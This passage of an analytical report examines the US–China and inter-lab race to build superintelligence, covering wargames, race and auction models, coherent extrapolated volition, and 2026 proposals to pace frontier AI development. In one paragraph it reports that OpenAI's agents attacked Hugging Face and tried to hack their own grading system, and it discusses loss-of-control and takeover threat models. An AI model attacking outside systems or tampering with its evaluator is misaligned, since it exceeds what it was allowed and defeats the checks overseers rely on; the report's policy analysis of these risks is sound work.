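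Amodei went further that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as wanting a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and hoping for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* suggests that the future described in the essay might secure the long-term hegemony of Western democracies.

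This strategy combines fear of a rival's power with hope that one's own values will win. A government that only wanted to be safe from attack could settle for matching its rival's strength, but an "eternal 1991" requires the rival to stay weaker permanently. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that Amodei calls this strategy the "entente" and that others privately call it "crush China". He argues that it is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

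Official bodies soon made the argument too. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Sam Altman had used the same comparison in 2015 for the project that became OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit laboratory.

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues cite the plan as an example of officials opposing regulation because the country might fall behind. They also quote the administration's aim of "global AI dominance" and say the administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would be properly aligned. So the administration fears a rival's power and hardly fears an accident. But it has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard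 to reconcile with Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, puts more weight on what could go wrong at home. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he doubts that "our social, political, and technological systems" are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. That doubt covers democracies as well as dictatorships. Axios describes him as deeply worried that governments, companies and the public underestimate the danger. In September he still maintained his older argument that refusing to build powerful AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. His fear of accidents is a reason to slow down, which conflicts with his fear of losing to those powers.

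### What China appears to want

China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030. The goal alarmed Musk and Brockman in 2017, and Altman later cited it in his article. But a country can try to lead in AI generally, by putting it into factories, hospitals and weapons, without racing to build a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman draw this distinction for American policy, and it applies to China's too.

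Rendall and colleagues say it is far from obvious that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to benefit from it. They also cite contrary evidence, an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Public statements can't settle the matter, because a government with a secret programme would have good reason to hide it.

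China also has reason to fear the United States. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists want each power to remain vulnerable to the other's weapons, so that neither can attack without suffering retaliation. An American superintelligence that could disable China's nuclear forces would end that balance. China's fear is of American power itself, so an American promise to use that power for good would do little to relieve it. Beijing cares about values too, as DeepSeek's political limits show, but those limits mainly protect the government's authority at home.

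### Acting out the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about how such a contest might unfold. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games that three organisers ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Most games had 8 to 12 players, though those at conferences had 20 to 60. The players formed four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

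Each turn stood for two years. Every team chose two policy actions and divided its research effort, openly or in secret. An organiser then decided what happened. The goal was "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that built it typically rolled dice to find out whether it was safe.

In the games, the winner's AI spread the winner's values, whether Chinese or Western. States that fell behind often fought to prevent this. They usually started with cyberattacks, but sometimes moved on to open warfare and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, largely to get its chip factories.

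Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, and both as more careful than the companies. The organisers offered the choice to delay in almost every game, but no team that was ready to deploy its AI ever delayed over an imminent safety concern. In the few games where the teams had agreed to slow down or work together, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

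The result about values is probably more an assumption than a discovery. The organisers designed the game and narrated its endings, so they largely decided what a Chinese or American AI would do. Real developers have had more trouble getting their values into their systems. Often, more than one team also finished on the last turn, which left no single winner to impose its values.

The portrayal of China is also weak evidence. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six elsewhere in Europe and one in Singapore, and the other eight were online. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Players with that concern may bring their own caution to the role of a Chinese official. The organisers noticed that even American players had trouble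 switching between a Democratic and a Republican president, so there's little reason to trust how players portrayed Xi Jinping.

The rules may also have made China look steadier, because the American team faced an election every two turns and had to pass extra checks before nationalising a company. The approaching end of the game could have encouraged attacks by either side, since players who start a war on the last turn don't have to deal with its consequences.

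The organisers acknowledge most of these limits. They also had written records for only 17 of the games, and they report that runners-up attacked in "quite a few" games without giving a number. The games are therefore more useful for showing how a war over AI could start than for estimating how likely one is.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman make a more general case against racing. They start from the beliefs of a race's supporters and argue that those beliefs are reasons not to race.

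Supporters of racing base their argument on the beliefs that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. To be decisive, the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, since other states could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a state that lost the race could still threaten to retaliate.

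If China's leaders believed this and saw an American project nearing completion, they would have reason to treat it as a threat to their country's existence and to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, but the buildings, electricity and researchers it needed would be very hard to hide. Or China might hold off attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no spare time for safety. Better protection against spies doesn't solve the problem, because China would have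 more reason to attack the project if it couldn't steal the technology.

The second danger is that the Americans lose control of their own system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is overall, but they argue that it is more likely, and would be worse, if the supporters' beliefs are true. A sudden leap in ability would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and a system able to overwhelm China's armed forces could presumably overwhelm America's too.

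The third danger remains even if the Americans keep control. A company, a project leader or a part of the security services would command the system and have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. A race to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman raised a similar objection to Musk controlling OpenAI.

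Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might race anyway. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. The United States races because it considers the 10% risk better than the 20% risk.

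American restraint would be safer for humanity as a whole. If China were also 10% likely to lose control, restraint would leave a 2% chance of that disaster (10% of 20%), compared with 10% if the United States went ahead. The United States accepts five times the danger because it considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, which is an enmity of 1 in the race model.

### Whether the two sides are trapped

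Many people think of an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that this race is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to have those last two numbers the wrong way round, but the explanation makes the intended order clear.)

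If the other state holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better if p is above 1/9, about 11%. With these numbers, each government needs only a little trust in the other, and inspections wouldn't have to be perfect.

But the illustration assumes that winning alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. Suppose a government is confident it can control its system and wants its values to prevail everywhere, so that winning alone is worth 12 to it. Racing then gets it 12 instead of 10 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is better in both cases, so the government will race however much it trusts its rival.

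Katzke and Futerman exclude this case by assuming that states want security and not expansion. That assumption is reasonable for a government that mainly fears its rival's power, but not for one that wants permanent dominance like that of the United States after the Soviet collapse in 1991. The more the contest is about values, the weaker their case for cooperation becomes, unless the fear of war or of losing control of AI outweighs the attraction of winning.

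*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall et al., October 2026) gives more reasons for that fear. The three risks are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. If China isn't yet racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start, and China could then win.

Rendall and colleagues are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it's hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless computing. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a state might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so two states could each overestimate their own strength and go to war expecting to win.

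The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, because the defender could take countermeasures. If he's right, the winner of the race would not dominate the loser, so China has less reason to attack an American project and the United States has less reason to hurry.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treats the danger as a reason to race. He wrote in June 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down near the end, spend extra time on alignment and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. The race model supports part of this, since a team with a larger lead can be more careful. But Rendall and colleagues point out that China would have to let the United States get that far without attacking, and that an American government would have to want to use its lead for safety, which they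 see little sign that the present one does.

### Whether stopping alone would hand China the lead

The usual reply to critics of the race is that if the United States stops, China will carry on and an authoritarian state will get AGI first. This is a serious objection to the United States stopping permanently on its own, but neither paper proposes that. Katzke and Futerman want each state to hold back provided the other does too. Rendall and colleagues want more work on safety, with or without China, and less talk of a race.

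The reply has more force against a temporary American pause, though how much depends on how far ahead the United States is. Altman claimed in 2024 that the country was ahead but that its lead was "far from guaranteed". In September 2026 Trump insisted that it was leading China "and all others". Neither man is a neutral judge, and neither gave the size of the lead in months, which is the measure that matters for a pause.

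Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and Chinese developers keep working at the same speed. A four-month American pause would halve the lead, while a twelve-month pause would put China four months in front. If the two countries were level, even a short pause would put China ahead. So the reply that a pause would put China ahead is weakest if Trump is right that the American lead is comfortable, and people who claim such a lead can't consistently say that any delay would lose the race.

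The American lead depends on security and chip exports as well as on how hard Americans work. If Chinese spies can copy American models, American progress helps China catch up, and a pause would leave less to steal. Such theft was among the most common events in the Intelligence Rising games. Chip exports to China can also shorten the lead. A government worried about losing its lead could restrict those exports and improve security at its AI companies before concluding that it has no time for safety.

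### The dialogue between Trump and Xi

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI. The dialogue doesn't oblige either government to slow down, and little evidence suggests it has yet changed how either develops AI. In their October paper, Rendall and colleagues still describe bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums as an important first step, but they may have finished writing before the agreement, since the latest news they cite is from mid-September.

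The two governments would probably find it easiest to cooperate on preventing accidents. Neither gains if the other loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a better alignment method, unlike those devices, could also help Beijing build a system that censors more reliably.

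The fear of a rival's values is hard to resolve through negotiation. The organisers of Intelligence Rising came to think that a good outcome often required the two sides to guarantee each other's autonomy, so that whoever won would leave the other's form of government alone. American leaders would have to accept Communist rule in China indefinitely, and Chinese leaders would have to accept democracies they couldn't control. Each side would also need some assurance that the winner would keep its word once nobody could force it to. They would also have to agree on whose autonomy counted, which would raise the question of Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

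## Proposals to share control of AI or agree on its pace

A government would fear losing the race less if it were promised autonomy. Sharing profits can't similarly reassure AI developers racing over values, but other proposals might, either by giving rivals less reason to fear each other's values or by stopping them all from cutting precautions.

### Values that favour no builder

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want after much more thought, and act on that instead of its programmers' values.

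Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this doesn't help Fred by handing him box A. Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew better. Yudkowsky's AI would estimate everyone's volition by asking what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so a simple majority would not decide. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the system should stop safely instead of guessing.

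One of Yudkowsky's aims was to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", meaning the procedure the AI starts with. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American building the same AI. The American would ignore an instruction to obey the Qur'an, so they need advice that he would also want them to follow. The best candidate is to consult everyone's considered wishes. If the terrorists are right that a wiser humanity would embrace Islam, they lose nothing, and the American can accept the proposal because he expects a different result.

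In the race model, developers who would all install this procedure have no reason to mind losing to each other, so their enmity is zero. Partial trust also raises safety. In the earlier example of a race purely for control, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 gave the leader a safety level of 25%. If each developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will cheat and install its own values, its average enmity falls to 0.24, and the leader's safety rises to about 83%.

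It is hard to give rivals grounds for even that much trust. A developer can't yet confirm what its own system values, let alone prove it to a competitor. Nobody has come close to building what Yudkowsky describes, and he thought writing it as an ordinary program would be hopeless. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this difficulty among the main problems, along with the possibility that human values would not converge however long people reflected. According to the wiki, Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, nevertheless restated it as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into a machine.

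Someone must also decide whose wishes count and how to combine them. Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, and the programmers choose the starting one. He would begin with the people alive today and let them decide later whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. That would not have settled the argument Musk says he had with Larry Page. Someone who thinks digital minds matter as much as people could object that consulting only people already takes Musk's side.

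Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would preview the outcome and could veto it. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also give one person a power worth fighting over. He asks whether careful projects that all wanted to avoid a fight would still have anything to fight about, and says he doesn't know.

### Asking the public to help write the rules

Developers can more easily ask living people what they want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. They chose a sample that roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on each other's statements and add their own. They cast about 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements, and Anthropic turned those with broad support into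 principles.

Roughly half of the ideas in the public's version were already in Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the system accessible. Anthropic trained one small model on each version and found that they were about equally capable and had similar political leanings, though the public's model showed less social bias.

The experiment had even less effect on Anthropic's product. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the experiment, about respecting the rights of disabled people.

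OpenAI tried something similar in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contested questions. It compared their rankings with the answers its Model Spec would favour and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages of the Model Spec and rejected or postponed other changes. The participants could show OpenAI where its rules were unpopular but could not require the company to change them.

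These exercises require the public to trust the company, which picks the participants, frames the questions and writes the final text. They do little to build trust between competitors. An OpenAI survey would probably not have eased Musk's worries about ChatGPT's politics, and a Chinese official has no reason to feel represented by 1,000 Americans. Keeping only statements with broad support also leaves out the disputes that make people want to win the race. A binding vote would reassure rivals more, particularly if every developer had to accept the result, but neither company offered one.

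### A speed limit for everyone

A limit on speed can make a race safer without settling the disagreement about values. Armstrong and colleagues did not include such a limit in their race model, but it is easy to add one as a minimum safety level. Suppose the two teams still have a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, and an enforceable rule holds both to a safety level of at least 0.7. The second team can no longer overtake by abandoning most of its precautions, so the leader can choose 0.9 without being overtaken. The risk of disaster falls from 75% to 10%, and both teams expect to do better.

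If only the leader accepts the minimum and stays at 0.7, the second team can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.5. Even so, the rule lowers the risk of disaster from 75% to about 50%. A leader that wanted only safety would accept this, but this leader also strongly dislikes losing, so its expected payoff falls from 0.25 to about 0.1. A developer that cares who wins therefore needs to know that its rivals are slowing down too.

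AI company employees called for pacing in a letter in July 2026. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for changing his mind about speed. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. And OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet.

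Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. Now he thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. Infobae fairly objects that letting outsiders observe a company is not the same as slowing down, but rivals have no reason to believe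 a promise to slow down if nobody can check it.

The second step also needs the government's help, because competitors that agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Amodei compared the third step to the treaties that limited nuclear missiles and called it just about possible. The dialogue between Trump and Xi at least gives the two governments a channel to discuss it.

### The replies, and the next eleven weeks

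*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse, but a company could still use the withheld model to build the next one. It would also have a powerful system that nobody else could use, which is what OpenAI's founders had feared from Google.

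However, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, told Trump that there had been too much alarm and that companies could choose their own pace.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed this to safety and security work, said the pause had a "real competitive cost", and complained that it didn't know whether rivals were following comparable standards. The second team in the model could face the same problem.

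Anthropic's evaluators started work during the autumn. The research group METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. This is some evidence that the evaluators can report unwelcome findings, since Anthropic was asking everyone to slow down. But Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

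On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was also slowing itself down. It had delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't ready. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help make later models more capable.

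Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up about half of a three-month lead. Still, the delay affects one training run, while METR's estimate of a doubling applies to the company's general pace. Smaller research projects also continued. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models, but it had announced two new ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

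Google apparently kept releasing models while Anthropic and OpenAI talked about pacing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, one of the companies closest to them was releasing models about as fast as it could.

### Who would set the limit

In his second essay, Amodei asks for a law that would require companies to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before a public release. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the authorities could block training or use if the risks were unacceptable. Evaluators would work inside each company. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and would have to meet safety standards that rose with its models'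 abilities.

The waiting period addresses a danger that ordinary release limits would not, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it. It could also reduce America's lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If each wait delayed American developers by its full length and China didn't slow down, two to six waits would eliminate the lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because safety work and research that doesn't use the new model could continue. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants tighter restrictions on chip exports and better protection against theft, to keep China from catching up while American companies slow down.

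OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became too much smarter than people. They wanted the industry to agree on a series of capability thresholds, and developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they would sooner do without superintelligence altogether than accept a version that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". Like the Charter's promise to help a rival, this position leaves OpenAI to judge whether the condition has been met.

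OpenAI suggested measuring capability with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower number is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. This single measure is convenient, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI promised to publish its figures, but outsiders can't check them because they come from its internal code. OpenAI didn't say where the first threshold should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

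OpenAI's plan would require competitors to trust each other's measurements and promises, while Amodei's would require them to trust the government. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, as objecting that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. A government with the power to block a company from training AI could favour a friendly rival, or demand changes to a system's values in return for approval. Clear legal procedures and independent courts would reduce that danger, but the race would still be political if politicians controlled the speed limit.

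Neither company proposes to stop. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China paused too, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause by everyone. If he wouldn't, fear of a worse developer explains less of Anthropic's conduct than its leaders usually suggest.

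### Whether the warnings are self-serving

Many people think the companies have another motive for warning about AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, sets out the case. It was published while both companies were preparing to sell shares. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said they were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as military uses of AI. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the government's testing centre, noted that the companies wanted to choose their own evaluators instead of asking for more government oversight.

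Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried about AI. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and in 2017 hoped that AI organisations could cooperate to avoid an arms race. His third argument is that a corporate plot of this kind would be very stupid.

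The first two arguments are strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the danger to sell shares. They are weaker evidence about the remedies, because a person can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit his own company, perhaps without noticing. Alexander also retells a story from *The New Yorker* about an adviser Amodei hired in 2017 to help OpenAI avoid such a race. According to the adviser, Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei's record is evidence of his own sincerity, but not of the sincerity of everyone who now agrees with him.

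The proposed law answers part of the sceptics' case. Amodei asks for mandatory testing and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they follow the rules, neither of which obviously benefits Anthropic. His rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups but not a newcomer trying to reach it. But Amodei risks little by asking for a law while Trump dismisses such fears as a "hoax" and shows no interest in passing one.

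Anthropic's delay is better evidence because it has already happened, but outsiders know about it only from Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its October prospectus, before presenting it as safety leadership in November. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something.

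Investors didn't seem to mind the second essay, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% the day it came out. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its stock indexes, so the rise isn't good evidence that Amodei wrote the essay to raise the price.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, agrees that the danger is real but distrusts the companies' response. He told the Associated Press that all the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's will to act. Evaluators inside Anthropic could test part of that accusation in January by reporting whether the company's safety work was ready when training began.

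## Whether racing for one's values defeats itself

In calling for a slowdown, Amodei concedes that racing can work against a racer's own aims. By entering, a developer may raise the risk of disaster so much that its better chance of winning isn't worth it. Every racer may end up worse off by its own standards than if none had raced. Or the race may change a company until it no longer acts on the values it entered to protect.

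### How much safety an entrant can give up

In the made-up example at the start, a developer would accept up to a 32.5% chance of disaster to compete. The condition below shows what that limit depends on. It is this report's own addition to the race model.

As before, a disaster scores 0, the developer's own safe victory scores 1, and its rival's safe victory scores 1 − e, where e is enmity. The chance that AGI arrives safely is s₀ if the developer stays out of the race and s₁ if it enters. If it enters, it beats the rival with probability p.

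If the developer stays out, the rival wins and the expected score is (1 − e)s₀. If it enters, the expected score is

s₁ × [p + (1 − p)(1 − e)], which simplifies to s₁ × [1 − e(1 − p)].

Entry therefore pays only if

s₁/s₀ > (1 − e)/(1 − e(1 − p)).

With an even chance of winning and an enmity of 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.75, so the developer can accept losing up to a quarter of the original safety. With an enmity of 0.1, it can accept losing only about 5%. The table gives the largest acceptable loss for other cases.

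| Enmity | 10% chance of winning | 25% chance of winning | 50% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 14% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 50% | 67% |

At an enmity of 1, the developer accepts any loss that leaves it some chance of a safe victory.

A developer that misjudges its rival or its own chances can easily land in the wrong cell. Suppose its founders believe they have an even chance of winning and that their enmity of 0.4 is justified. If their real chance is 25%, and knowing the rival better would lower their enmity to 0.1, racing is worth a loss of at most 3% of safety, not the 25% their beliefs imply. OpenAI's founders were at risk of this mistake, given how little evidence they offered for their fear of DeepMind.

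The limit is also specific to the developer. Someone outside the companies who doesn't mind which of them wins has an enmity of 0, and for that person no loss of safety is acceptable. Entering the race can therefore succeed by the founders' standards and still be bad for nearly everyone else.

So far the calculation assumes that AGI is equally safe whoever builds it, which a careful entrant would dispute. Let s_E be the chance of safety if the entrant wins and s_R the chance if the rival wins after the entrant has joined. Entry then pays if

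p × s_E + (1 − p)(1 − e) × s_R > (1 − e)s₀.

Suppose the rival would have been 90% safe on its own, enmity is 0.1, and each side is equally likely to win. If the entrant is also 90% safe, it does better by entering as long as the rival's safety stays above 80%. If the entrant is only as safe as the rival, that threshold rises to about 85%.

With an enmity of 0.4, the careful entrant has a reason to compete until the rival's safety falls below 30%. At that point the overall chance of disaster has risen from 10% to 40%, but the entrant, which has not compromised on safety itself, would be as well off by its own standards as if it had stayed out.

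A much safer entrant can help everybody. Suppose the rival alone would be 80% safe, and the entrant is 95% safe but hurries the rival down to 70%. If each is equally likely to win, the outcome is 82.5% safe on average, so someone with no preference between the two should welcome the entry. Anthropic needs a case of this kind if it wants to persuade people who don't share its opinion of its rivals.

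### When every racer has the same kind of aim

A developer can get this calculation right and still be worse off because its rivals have made the same one. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls a theory about what to do "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that each person's aims will be worse achieved if everyone successfully follows it than if nobody does. In direct self-defeat, the harm comes from doing what the theory recommends. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, contrasts this with indirect self-defeat, where it comes from trying to follow the theory or from being disposed to.

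Parfit argues that a theory can't directly defeat itself if it gives everyone one common aim, because people who together achieve that aim as well as possible have, by definition, each followed the theory successfully. A theory can defeat itself directly only if it gives different people different aims. Making AGI go well for humanity is a common aim if people agree on what going well means, but people who each want AGI to have their own values instead of others' have different aims.

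OpenAI and Anthropic both claim to share the common aim. If they do, and their competition still makes things worse, at least one of them may have misjudged the other, a mistake that better evidence might correct. They could also be stuck in a coordination problem, in which each does the best it can given what the other is doing, but both could do better by changing together. Parfit thinks that in such cases the shared aim fails to direct people towards the best outcome, which is a milder fault than directing them away from it. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma between states has a similar form. But if the companies want different values to prevail, both could judge everything correctly and still end up worse off.

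An all-pay auction, in which every contestant pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins, shows how much worse off racing can leave the contestants. A race to AGI is similar because the company that finishes second has still spent its research budget and skipped tests to save time.

In *Extremism Drives Out Moderation*, Klose and Kovenock (2012) study contests in which losers care who wins. They define a contestant's "reach" as the most it would pay to win for certain instead of seeing a particular rival win. Suppose the winner gains 10 in money, while the loser gets no money and loses 30 because it has to live with the winner's values. The reach is then 10 − (−30) = 40.

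Two equal rivals can't settle on fixed bids, because each would want to bid slightly more than the other. In equilibrium, each picks its bid at random, with every amount from 0 to 40 equally likely. The average bid is 20, so the two together spend 40 on average. Each has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 30, which averages −10, and spends an average of 20 on its bid. Each rival thus expects −30 overall, the same as if it had lost without bidding.

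If the loser didn't mind the winner's values, the rivals would be competing only for the 10 that the winner receives. They would spend 10 between them, and each would expect a net payoff of 0. Fear of the other side's values quadruples their spending without increasing what the winner receives.

An agreement to split the money equally helps a little. The winner then gets 5 and the loser −25, so the reach and total spending both fall to 30, and each rival expects −25. If they tossed a coin instead of bidding, and the winner kept all the money, each would expect −10. Sharing the money therefore improves each rival's expected payoff by 5, compared with 20 for avoiding the contest. The problem with the Windfall Clause thus also arises in a model without disasters.

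Since each rival expects −30 anyway, either could withdraw without expecting a worse result, and the other would win while giving up almost nothing. On these terms, OpenAI would have lost little by keeping its promise to stop competing and help a rival. Real developers would rarely agree to withdraw, because each tends to think it has a better than even chance of winning.

Parfit would not call the auction a true prisoner's dilemma, because bidding isn't always the better choice. A contestant who is certain that the other will bid 40 should bid nothing. He has similar doubts about the standard example, the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side might have had to choose its secret research before learning what the other had chosen, but production and deployment were visible and the two sides faced the same decision repeatedly, so restraint by one could lead to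 later restraint by the other. AI companies are in a similar position. A rival's training run may be secret for months, but its releases are public and more follow, so the companies have more chances to reach mutual restraint than two bidders submitting sealed bids.

The auction is also too pessimistic because whoever spends the most always wins. If luck matters, contestants spend less. Klose and Kovenock compare the two kinds of contest with three contestants, two "radicals" and a "centrist". In one version, everyone values their own victory at 1. Each radical values the centrist's victory at 0.5 and the other radical's at 0.25, while the centrist values either radical's victory at 0.5. The total value to all three is highest if the centrist wins.

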